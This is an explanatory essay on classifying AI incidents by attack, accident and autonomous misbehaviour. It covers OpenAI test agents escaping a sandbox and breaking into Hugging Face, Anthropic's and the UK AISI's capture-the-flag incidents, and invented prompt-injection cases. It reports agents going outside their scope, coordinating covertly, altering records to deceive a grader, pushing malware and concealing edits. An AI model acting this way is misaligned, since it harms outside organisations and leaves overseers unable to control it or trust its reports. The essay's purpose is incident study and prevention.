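# AI incidents with several causes: when attack, accident and autonomous misbehaviour overlap

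## What it means for an AI incident to have several origins

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) applies this definition to AI agents, programs that use an AI model to choose actions, carry them out through software tools and react to the results.

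People who deal with AI incidents commonly sort them by origin into attacks, accidents and autonomous misbehaviour. An attack is a hostile human act. An accident is human error or a technical fault, without hostile intent. Autonomous misbehaviour is a harmful action that an AI agent chose without being told to by an attacker or anyone with authority over it. Some incidents fall under more than one label. In July 2026, for example, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attacker, whereas OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the company's own models acting against the goals of their tasks while being tested with reduced safeguards.

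A compound-origin incident is one to which at least two of the three origins contributed. A contributing cause is any factor that helped to bring about the harm or made it larger. The harm need not be dramatic. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to its user's computer that made unintended changes to the system and left the machine unusable. The agent chose those changes itself, using access the user had granted. Databases, statutes, courts and response plans all have to classify events like these, and it is an open question whether a scheme that assigns each incident a single origin can do so without leaving out causes that somebody ought to repair.

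### What the labels decide

The label given to an incident can determine who leads the response. Under the U.S. Code (2011), most investigations by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency for transport accidents, take priority over those of other federal bodies. If the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chairman, determines that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident, the board must give priority to the FBI. This does not otherwise affect the board's authority to continue its own investigation, so one agency can lead without anyone having to settle on a single cause.

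Labels also affect which legal rules apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, intent in Anglo-American tort and criminal law can make a person responsible for consequences that would otherwise count as too remote. A later human actor can also relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability by intervening voluntarily, independently and with great culpability. A company that left a system badly protected may therefore have reason to call an incident an "attack" rather than an "accident". The rule on intervening actors covers responsible human beings, and it is unclear how it would apply to an AI agent's own choice.

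The labels' remaining use is to help choose what to fix, and researchers have mostly built their categories for this purpose.

### Where the categories came from

By 2019, the prevailing approach divided AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically (most clearly, with malice), and accidents, where AI systems behave in unintended ways. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that both categories focus attention, and then policy, on the last step before the harm. Their main example was the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. The engineers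 were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this a structural cause and compared it to the slope in an avalanche. Asking what made the slope so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. Such commercial pressure can contribute to an accident, a successful attack or an agent's misbehaviour, and an investigator who settles for one of those labels has little reason to look for the pressure.

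The 2019 notion of an accident covered both a burnt-out sensor and a system pursuing the wrong goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, separates the two. It calls harm a mistake when the AI system does not know that its outputs will cause it, and misalignment when the system knowingly causes it against the developer's intent. "Knowingly" is broad here and includes a bias that training has made instinctive. The paper's other two categories are misuse and structural risk. It distinguishes the categories by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because a hostile user and a hostile model require different defences.

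They also warn that these areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". In their example, a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They expect measures from each area to remain useful in such mixed cases, and leave the question of whether particular combinations need their own measures to future work.

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hoffmann (2025) identifies three intentional and three unintentional mechanisms. She derived them from cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely on press reports, then checked the scheme against a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures were the most common mechanism, with 89 incidents. The totals for all the mechanisms add up to more than 200 because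 several can contribute to one incident.

| Origin | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Shah and colleagues | Hoffmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Misuse | Misuse | Harm by design; AI misuse; attacks on AI systems |
| Accident | Accident | Mistakes | AI failures; failures of human oversight; integration harm |
| Autonomous misbehaviour | Accident | Misalignment | No separate class; mostly AI failures |

The correspondence is approximate. For instance, harm by design includes weapons that armed forces use lawfully, and integration harm is damage from a system that works but is used in an unsuitable setting.

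Hoffmann treats the line between intentional and unintentional harm as a convenience. She writes that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle, and that outsiders seldom see enough of a company's decisions to place a case on it. When the evidence is unclear, she assumes the harm was unintentional. This rule is defensible, but it means that some cases are classed as unintentional because information is missing. She keeps the categories because the remedies differ. Security practices can reduce misuse but not integration harm, and performance testing can reduce AI failures but will not make a human supervisor more attentive. This is a good argument for distinguishing causes, but not for recording only one per incident.

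### Three senses of "attack"

The word "attack" can refer to the form of an act, the intent behind it or what the victim experiences. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes definitions of each kind in its *attack* entry. One requires "malicious activity". Another covers any attempt to gain unauthorised access to a system and does not mention motive. A third requires that a threat has become real and has damaged, for example, the confidentiality or availability of a computer resource, which is roughly what the victim experiences.

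A single document can use more than one of these senses. A glossary from the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2017) defines an attack by its form but an attacker as a party with malicious intent, so, read literally, an attack can happen without an attacker. The Hugging Face intrusion comes close to that description. It involved unauthorised access, and the victim called in the police, but SANS Internet Storm Center concluded in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* that there was "no external adversary".

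As an origin, "attack" means only a hostile human act, whether the AI system is the target or the tool. Hoffmann's category "attacks on AI systems" is narrower, because she classifies a criminal's use of a chatbot against someone else as misuse.

### How causes combine, and how to test for them

An investigator can test whether a factor contributed to the harm by asking whether the harm would have occurred, or been as large, without it. Lawyers call the first question, whether the harm would have occurred at all, the but-for test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as by far the dominant explicit test for factual causation in tort and criminal law.

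The removal test works well when causes are jointly necessary, meaning that the harm required all of them. For example, hidden instructions on a web page do nothing to an agent that ignores them, and an agent that would obey such instructions may run for years without encountering any. Removing either one prevents the harm, so both count as causes. The test also works when a trigger starts the harm and an amplifier enlarges it, as long as the investigator asks about the size of the harm as well as whether it occurred.

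The but-for test fails when either of two causes was enough to produce the harm. The standard legal example is a pair of fires that merge and burn down a house, either of which would have destroyed it alone. The house would have burned without the first fire, and also without the second, so the test counts neither as a cause. Something similar could happen with data if an intruder published a company's customer list in the same minute as a misconfigured agent posted it on a public page. The list would have become public even if only one of them had happened. The test also fails when there are three causes and any two would have been enough, because no single one was necessary.

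Courts reject the conclusion that nobody burned the house down. Legal theorists have proposed counting a factor as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. By this test, the intruder and the misconfigured agent are both causes, because each forms such a set with the same unguarded list.

The legal answer depends on timing. If the first fire has already destroyed the house when the second arrives, only the first is a cause. In the data example, an intruder who publishes the list on Monday is the only cause, even if an agent would have posted it on Tuesday. A court can therefore ignore the agent when deciding who caused the loss, but a security team can't, because the agent's fault is still there.

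The test's answer may be a guess. The Encyclopedia cites a case in which a life preserver was missing from a tug and a crewman drowned. Applying the test means guessing whether anyone would have thought to throw the life preserver, and thrown it far enough. Deciding whether a better-trained agent would have refused a particular instruction requires the same sort of guess. The test also counts too many things as causes. For example, timber in Scotland was probably necessary for the defeat of the Spanish Armada. A practical limit for incident work is to keep only the factors that somebody could have changed. When a factor fits two of their categories, Ezell and colleagues similarly advise analysts to record it wherever it best helps to identify a remedy.

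### Where the origins overlap

Three kinds of overlap recur in incidents with AI agents.

An adversary may exploit a latent flaw, usually through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material an agent reads so that it treats them as commands. Ezell and colleagues describe an agent that sends a user's private information to a third party after reading a malicious web page. The page is one cause, and the developer's failure to filter what the agent reads is another. Security researchers have shown that a prompt injection sent by email can extract sensitive information from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, without the user's knowledge. If a criminal used the same method, the incident would require both an attack and an accident.

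A hijacked agent follows an attacker's instructions while running with its owner's permissions, and it may go beyond what the attacker wanted. For example, an intruder might want one password, and the agent might delete a database while looking for it. The intruder triggered the harm, but the agent chose to delete the database, and the deletion may do much more damage than the theft of the password.

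Misuse may also lead an agent to escalate in ways nobody ordered. Here the hostile person runs the agent rather than hijacking it. A fraudster might tell an agent to collect staff addresses from one company's website, and the agent might then break into a supplier that holds a fuller list. Hoffmann notes that systems built for harm can themselves fail and do more damage than anyone intended. Calling the whole episode an attack accurately describes what the fraudster did, but leaves out that the agent broke into the supplier without being told to.

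### One email, three labels

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the software-security organisation OWASP's list of risks, describes a mail assistant that can send messages although it only needs to read them. An invented case based on that outline combines the three origins.

A company gives an office agent access to a manager's mailbox so that it can summarise incoming mail. The employee who sets it up chooses an extension that can also send messages and open the payroll folder. An outsider emails the manager and hides an instruction in the message for the agent to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. The agent forwards the invoice. Without being told to, it also sends the recipient 400 payroll files as supporting records.

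By the removal test, the leak has three contributing causes. Without the email or the permission to send, nothing leaks. Without the agent's initiative, one document leaks instead of 401. The test cannot divide the blame into shares, because the numbers of documents kept from leaking by removing each cause (401, 401 and 400) add up to 1,202, about three times the number that leaked.

If the company records an attack, it blocks the sender, tells the police and perhaps buys a better mail filter. The agent can still send messages and read the payroll, so another hidden instruction would only have to get past the filter. If the company records an accident, it removes the extra permissions and reviews how staff install extensions. The outsider can still email other firms, and the developer never learns that its agent sends confidential files without being asked. If the company records autonomous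 misbehaviour, the case goes to the developer, who may train the agent to stay within its task. Even if that training worked, the agent would keep its excess permissions and would still hand over a single invoice when a stranger's email told it to.

Removing the permission to send, probably the easiest of the necessary causes to remove, would have prevented this leak, but it would not be enough on its own. There is a good case for starting with it. OWASP treats excessive agency as a weakness that allows damage "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction", whether that is a malicious email or a badly written but innocent request. But without the permission, the agent could still obey hidden text. Even an agent that can only read and summarise could give the manager a false summary, with the outsider's bank details in place of a supplier's.

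## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them away from outside systems. They spent three days breaking into Hugging Face, which no human had told them to access. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories.

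The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each task hides a string of data, called a flag, which an agent must retrieve to prove it succeeded. The agents ran on two models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model of similar size. Between late June and late August, OpenAI and Hugging Face classified the same events in several ways, and each classification affected what they did next.

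### Warnings that looked like test activity

The trouble began in training, two months before the intrusion. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible by blocking the agent's internet access. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. Four days later another agent used Artifactory to leave a note asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that OpenAI intended to work alone were now exchanging messages. They could do this without exploiting a security flaw because OpenAI had given them shared login credentials. By 26 May some agents had also found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory.

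A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that the agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Hacking tests are supposed to produce behaviour that looks hostile, so the alert may no longer have seemed alarming once responders knew its source. The agents had obtained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before the alert, but responders found evidence of that only in July.

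Heavy agent traffic brought Artifactory down late on 4 July. The next day responders opened a security incident, found the compromise and took the service offline. They removed the shared credentials from new runs, blocked the flaw the agents had used to become administrators, and reported it to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Evaluations resumed on 7 July on a rebuilt service.

OpenAI's response to the security breach was fast and fairly thorough, but the repairs addressed how the agents had gained control of Artifactory, not why they had tried. In its August summary, OpenAI acknowledged that the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant, although colleagues had seen the board in May and again in June. The rebuild wiped the board only as a side effect. OpenAI then restarted its tests with a research model that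 had trained while the first board and its internet route were open.

### Two companies investigate one intrusion

By 8 July the agents had regained internet access through a different weakness and started a new message board. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. The next day agents combined stolen access with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software and began running commands on its servers. In under 13 hours they went from a single worker process to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They also used accounts on other companies' services to store files and relay traffic. By the time Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, most of the agents on the board had already stopped. A large group of runs ended together early on 12 July, probably because an outside process killed them, and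 the investigators never learned why.

On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion by an "autonomous AI agent system". It did not know which model had powered the agents, but suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Both possibilities fit an attack by a hostile outsider, which was a reasonable assumption during a break-in.

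The assumption did little harm to the clean-up, because the technical steps would have been the same whoever was behind the intrusion. Hugging Face closed the weaknesses in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and told law enforcement. Safeguards on other companies' models caused more trouble when Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models it first tried refused the work because their filters could not distinguish an investigator's copy of malicious commands from an intruder's. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines.

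While Hugging Face was looking for an unknown attacker, it could not warn the company whose agents were responsible. OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected. Willison (2026) drew attention to this exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. In his phrase "accidental attack", the word "attack" describes the form of the act, since nobody had intended it. OpenAI still saw the intrusion as something that had happened to a supplier. If it had treated the Artifactory breach as a problem of agents cooperating without permission, it might have asked a different question when it read about autonomous agents loose in another company's systems.

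Meanwhile, the agents were still active on OpenAI's own network. On 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster, and an alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to start shutting down ExploitGym. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own clean-up, and had found the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server while investigating. The matching credentials and server name linked the two companies' investigations, a week after the agents had lost access to Hugging Face.

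In a public statement the next day, OpenAI (2026) called the event a "security incident" and said the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had gone to Hugging Face for the answers. Most of the immediate measures were security work, such as tighter infrastructure controls, forensics and a patch from the vendor, though the company also wrote that it needed to strengthen its models' alignment. In September, OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first understood the event "primarily as a security issue" and later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

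The second reading led OpenAI to search its training records, where it found causes that a purely technical repair would have missed. During one of the runs that produced the research model, agents had increasingly probed the systems around them and were sometimes rewarded for it. In the technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories" and said it was adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its response plan.

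### What the agents were trying to do

The fullest outside account of the agents' conduct is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it with a colleague from the safety research group Redwood Research. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

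OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them communicated on the board, and about 700 of those joined the intrusion. They divided up the work, handed projects to successors and sometimes sacrificed their own chances on the test to get information for the rest. Most of the agents had a task that could not be solved in the intended way, and they focused on how to pass anyway.

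Their answer to that question depended on the mistaken belief that an automated grader would check how they had obtained each flag. They had concluded this after reading the ExploitGym paper, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out from public material what the flags must be. According to METR, they could have submitted these flags and received a perfect score. Instead they spent days looking for a way to fool the supposed check, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding out how the grader worked.

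OpenAI's first statement gave a different motive, which was to steal the answers. The evidence favours METR's version, but not overwhelmingly. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It classified the main motive as understanding or reaching the grader for about 60 agents, and as finding solutions or records for about 30. METR had no time to inspect these classifications closely and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. The motive matters for prevention because securing the answers would not stop an agent that already has them.

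The agents generally knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged that the break-in was outside the intended scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused. One agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the agent that proposed it complied. But ethical doubts seldom changed what agents did. None alerted a human, and METR's search found only between three and six that considered it. Some agents altered records of their own actions, affecting about 7% of the transcripts. The alterations METR found were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated grader rather than people.

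These findings have limits. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and could examine only the period OpenAI set, from 26 June to 13 July. They agreed the questions with the company, which could redact non-public information, though METR reported that no unmarked redaction was important to its conclusions. They could not question the research model, which accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved. The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the intrusion. It made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. The broad picture is probably reliable, since the messages and OpenAI's own investigation support it, but the percentages are rough.

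### Removing the causes one at a time

As far as anyone has found, no hostile human took part in this incident. That leaves accident and autonomous misbehaviour as its origins. The incident had at least seven contributing causes, and the table applies the removal test to each.

| Contributing cause | Origin | The intrusion without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards reduced for the test | Accident | Much less likely |
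| Tasks that were unintentionally impossible | Accident | Probably much smaller, perhaps none |
| Shared Artifactory credentials | Accident | Still possible in July; the earlier effect is unclear |
| Unknown software flaws | Accident | None by this route, but no single flaw was essential |
| Leaked Hugging Face credentials | Accident | Probably none by this route |
| Training for persistence | Accident | Smaller, perhaps none |
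| The agents' own decisions | Autonomous misbehaviour | None, if nearly all had declined |

"Accident" fits some of these only loosely, because OpenAI deliberately reduced the safeguards and trained for persistence. Its mistake was underestimating what would follow.

OpenAI removed the shared credentials from new runs on 5 and 6 July, and by 8 July the agents had built another message board without them. The credentials were therefore not necessary for the July board, though they may have mattered earlier. The research model trained while the first board was in use, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced improvised communication between agents. Removing the credentials in April might have prevented a habit that persisted after they were removed in July.

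The software flaws follow a similar pattern. OpenAI blocked the one that had given agents administrator rights in June, and the agents found others. Any particular flaw therefore fails the but-for test, as either of two merging fires does, although the agents needed some flaw to leave the sandbox and some flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers. This is a good reason to fix the design as well as the bug. After the intrusion, OpenAI removed Artifactory from that research environment.

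Any particular leaked credential was just as replaceable. Agents had already found six exposed Hugging Face tokens in May, and revoking those would not have affected the 14 they found in July. But the agents probably needed some leaked credentials for this route. They also tried to open their own Hugging Face accounts, and OpenAI told METR it had seen no attempt succeed.

The evidence that impossible tasks were a cause is statistical. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task is not always impossible, but ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Without impossible tasks, agents would have had much less reason to use the board. It might still have existed, because a single frustrated agent is enough to post the first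 useful message, and tasks can be impossible for ordinary reasons, as with the Google Drive links in May.

After the incident, OpenAI tested the effect of the safeguards by running ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. In some settings, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. That is a large reduction, but the incident involved 700 agents, and once one agent had found a way in, the others could copy it. OpenAI also could not simply have left every safeguard on, because its production filters would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe, and the purpose of the test was to see what the models could do without them.

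Monitoring the agents would have been a more practical change. OpenAI already had software that monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but had not applied it to these evaluations. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Whether that would have prevented the breach depends on how the team responded. The run had continued after the 27 June alert, two weeks before the breach.

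Persistence at least made the intrusion larger. OpenAI had trained the research model to keep working on hard problems, and the model's agents joined the message board more often when they had more room to reason. They also found most of the new ways in. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents involved, and one of its agents reproduced a break-in technique that the research model's agents had developed. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol would have reached Hugging Face on its own, but its involvement shows that an agent could join in without the research model's particular training.

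METR looked at 533 agents that were already established on the board when the intrusion began and found that more than 90% of them quickly took part. The few that declined did not change the outcome because hundreds of others carried on, so the intrusion depended on the agents' shared willingness rather than on any single agent's choice. The agents also influenced one another. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation, but the second had no authority to give it, so the incident still counts as autonomous misbehaviour.

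OpenAI's training had rewarded agents for getting round obstacles, including in ways the company did not intend, and this probably contributed to the intrusion. Fixing either the model's tendency to look for a way out or the weakness in the sandbox would have left the other problem in place.

### The dispute over the word "rogue"

OpenAI's statement of 21 July did not contain the word "rogue". By the next day the word was in the headlines, and *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed the description to the company. The OECD's incident monitor entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), gives the cause as the AI system's "malfunction" during testing. Officials offered little guidance on which description to use, and *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported that the FBI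 declined to comment.

Some experts objected to the word "rogue" because it drew attention away from people. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had not run amok. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, adding that it had done so by cheating. He thought that letting it get so far was perhaps slightly reckless. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argued in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that switching off safeguards was a human decision, that the system had followed its instructions, and that talk of an AI acting on its own deflected some of the criticism from the company.

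Cools was right about the safeguards, and the later reports added more human choices to his list, including the advice of 27 June and the restart on 7 July. Later evidence weakened the claim that the agents followed their instructions. ExploitGym's instructions told each agent to use one specified vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail. METR found many agents that understood this and looked for ways round it, and none that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. That evidence appeared five weeks after Woodward and Cools spoke in July. Their point that the goal came from OpenAI still holds. The agents were trying to pass the test they had been given, and nobody has shown that they had a hostile purpose of their own.

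Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word "rogue", telling Stokel-Walker that it fits behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended and need not imply that a model has developed malicious goals. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown's CSET, stressed how much the agents had done without direction, particularly that they had apparently picked Hugging Face as a target themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* goes further, arguing that attempts to play the event down as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue miss the point. That is a fair reply to anyone who denies that the agents misbehaved, but a less convincing reason to treat the faulty test and the missed warnings as secondary, because either could have let a different model do the same.

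Much of the argument comes from expecting one word to cover both what the agents did and who should have prevented it. The blogger thezvi avoided this in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* by describing a failure of supervision and procedure "on top of the misalignment and infrastructure failures". OpenAI gave a similar account in August.

The evidence for that account is uneven, however. METR investigated the agents' behaviour, but the agreed scope left out how that behaviour had arisen in training, whether the safeguards were adequate and how well OpenAI had responded. On those subjects the public depends largely on OpenAI's own report. CrowdStrike, a security firm hired by OpenAI, checked some of the report's main findings. Cools therefore had some reason to worry that attention to the agents would shield the people in charge of them, although he was wrong about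 what the agents had been told to do.

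## Security tests that reached real systems: the Anthropic and UK AI Security Institute incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched its security tests for similar events. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. It found a fourth in August, among runs its first search had missed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people.

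In all of these tests, people had ordered an AI agent to break into a practice target. Nobody involved wanted to harm a real organisation, so the order was an attack in form only. The possible origins are again accident and autonomous misbehaviour, but they are harder to separate than they were at Hugging Face, because the agents had permission to hack something and, in Anthropic's tests, also had false information about where they were.

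### Four exercises with an unintended internet connection

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, covers all four Anthropic incidents. Each took place in a capture-the-flag exercise built by an outside partner, Irregular. In these exercises, as in ExploitGym, the agent has to retrieve a hidden flag. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported that a misunderstanding caused the error. The prompts did not list which systems belonged to the exercise, and the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's public products.

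| Model | What took it outside the exercise | Signs that the systems were real | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials in the exercise gave access to the internet | Genuine web addresses and sign-up checks | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | A live website with hundreds of users | The company's system stopped responding |
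| Internal research model | The exercise shut down its target after 24 hours | Genuine security certificates, then a real company's name | The model recognised the company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable | Machines that it thought might be unrelated | The model used up its budget |

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that routinely examine new packages. One of these systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's live database. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 downloaded the email addresses of a real company's users and deleted an account.

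The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end the task when it lost its target, but a second misconfiguration had disabled the command for doing so. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a stranger's machine and read one person's private information. A working command might well have prevented the break-in. When Anthropic reran part of the research model's session and offered it a way to quit without penalty, the model quit every time within four turns of losing its target.

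Only the research model stopped because it had recognised a real victim. In July Anthropic singled out this behaviour, "recognizing that a target is real and stopping without being prompted", as what it most wanted to see, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*. For its September analysis, Anthropic restarted the model many times from the moment of recognition, and the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but the good outcome reported in July was probably lucky.

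### Why Anthropic changed its verdict

Anthropic's first report described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that their targets were simulated. Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now attributed the conduct to two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. In biased reasoning, a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Recklessness is a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm.

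The evidence against Mythos 5 is the most detailed. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the incident in isolation, and the copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion for only 1%. At one step, it wrote that a sign-up check "smells like the REAL internet". At the next, it wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would not be acceptable, then concluded that it was probably in a simulation and continued.

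Anthropic also edited the record of the session and let the model continue from there. When Anthropic added stronger evidence that the internet was real, just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns, the same share as without the stronger evidence. A blunt statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative.

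The timing of a warning also mattered. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity made it more likely to continue what it was doing.

Opus 4.7 instead identified the company as real but treated it as a participant arranged by the organisers. Adding a registration record for a long-established business therefore made little difference. The model acted against the company in 67% of reruns with the record and 69% without it. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. With the notice, the model's remaining actions were mostly reading, such as browsing public pages.

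These results explain how Anthropic could call the models' conduct misaligned even though people had given the order and made the configuration error. The order covered only a fictional company, so the models had no authorisation to enter a real one, and they had enough evidence to stop and check. Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended, so the misconfiguration was a necessary cause. Anthropic's testing before release was another weak point, because it had never included an exercise that both mixed real and simulated features and had no permitted solution.

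### The UK institute's test

AISI had connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human intruder. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two practice networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 out-of-scope actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

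In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the exercise by the permitted means, then found that a machine in the practice network was contacting GitHub, a site where developers share code. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that the model searched GitHub for a project from which it thought the machine downloaded software, and chose one whose developers had no connection with the test. It then submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

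When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. This was worse than the behaviour in Anthropic's four incidents, in which the company found no attempt at concealment. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the out-of-scope activity began, and ended all the runs within an hour.

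An error in the prompt was part of the explanation. According to Constantin, the instructions wrongly told the model that the intended route to the solution was off limits. In a number of runs, the agent therefore believed that it could not solve the exercise without going outside its scope. AISI thought that tasks which seem nearly impossible push models towards more transgressive solutions, but it also found agents trying such solutions in runs where they had the instructions they needed. The faulty prompt was therefore not necessary for out-of-scope behaviour in general, though it may have been in the worst run.

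The AISI incident clearly could not have happened without the open internet connection. Willison emphasised this, writing that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" with the models' safety filters turned off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) also records that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the safeguards were off, but Anthropic called the episode a serious failure of alignment. The two descriptions are compatible. AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

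AISI first addressed the human causes. It paused its riskiest security tests until it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, AISI, 2026). It then studied the model separately in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), which defined alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including by respecting the limits it has been given.

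### What happened when researchers told the model the truth

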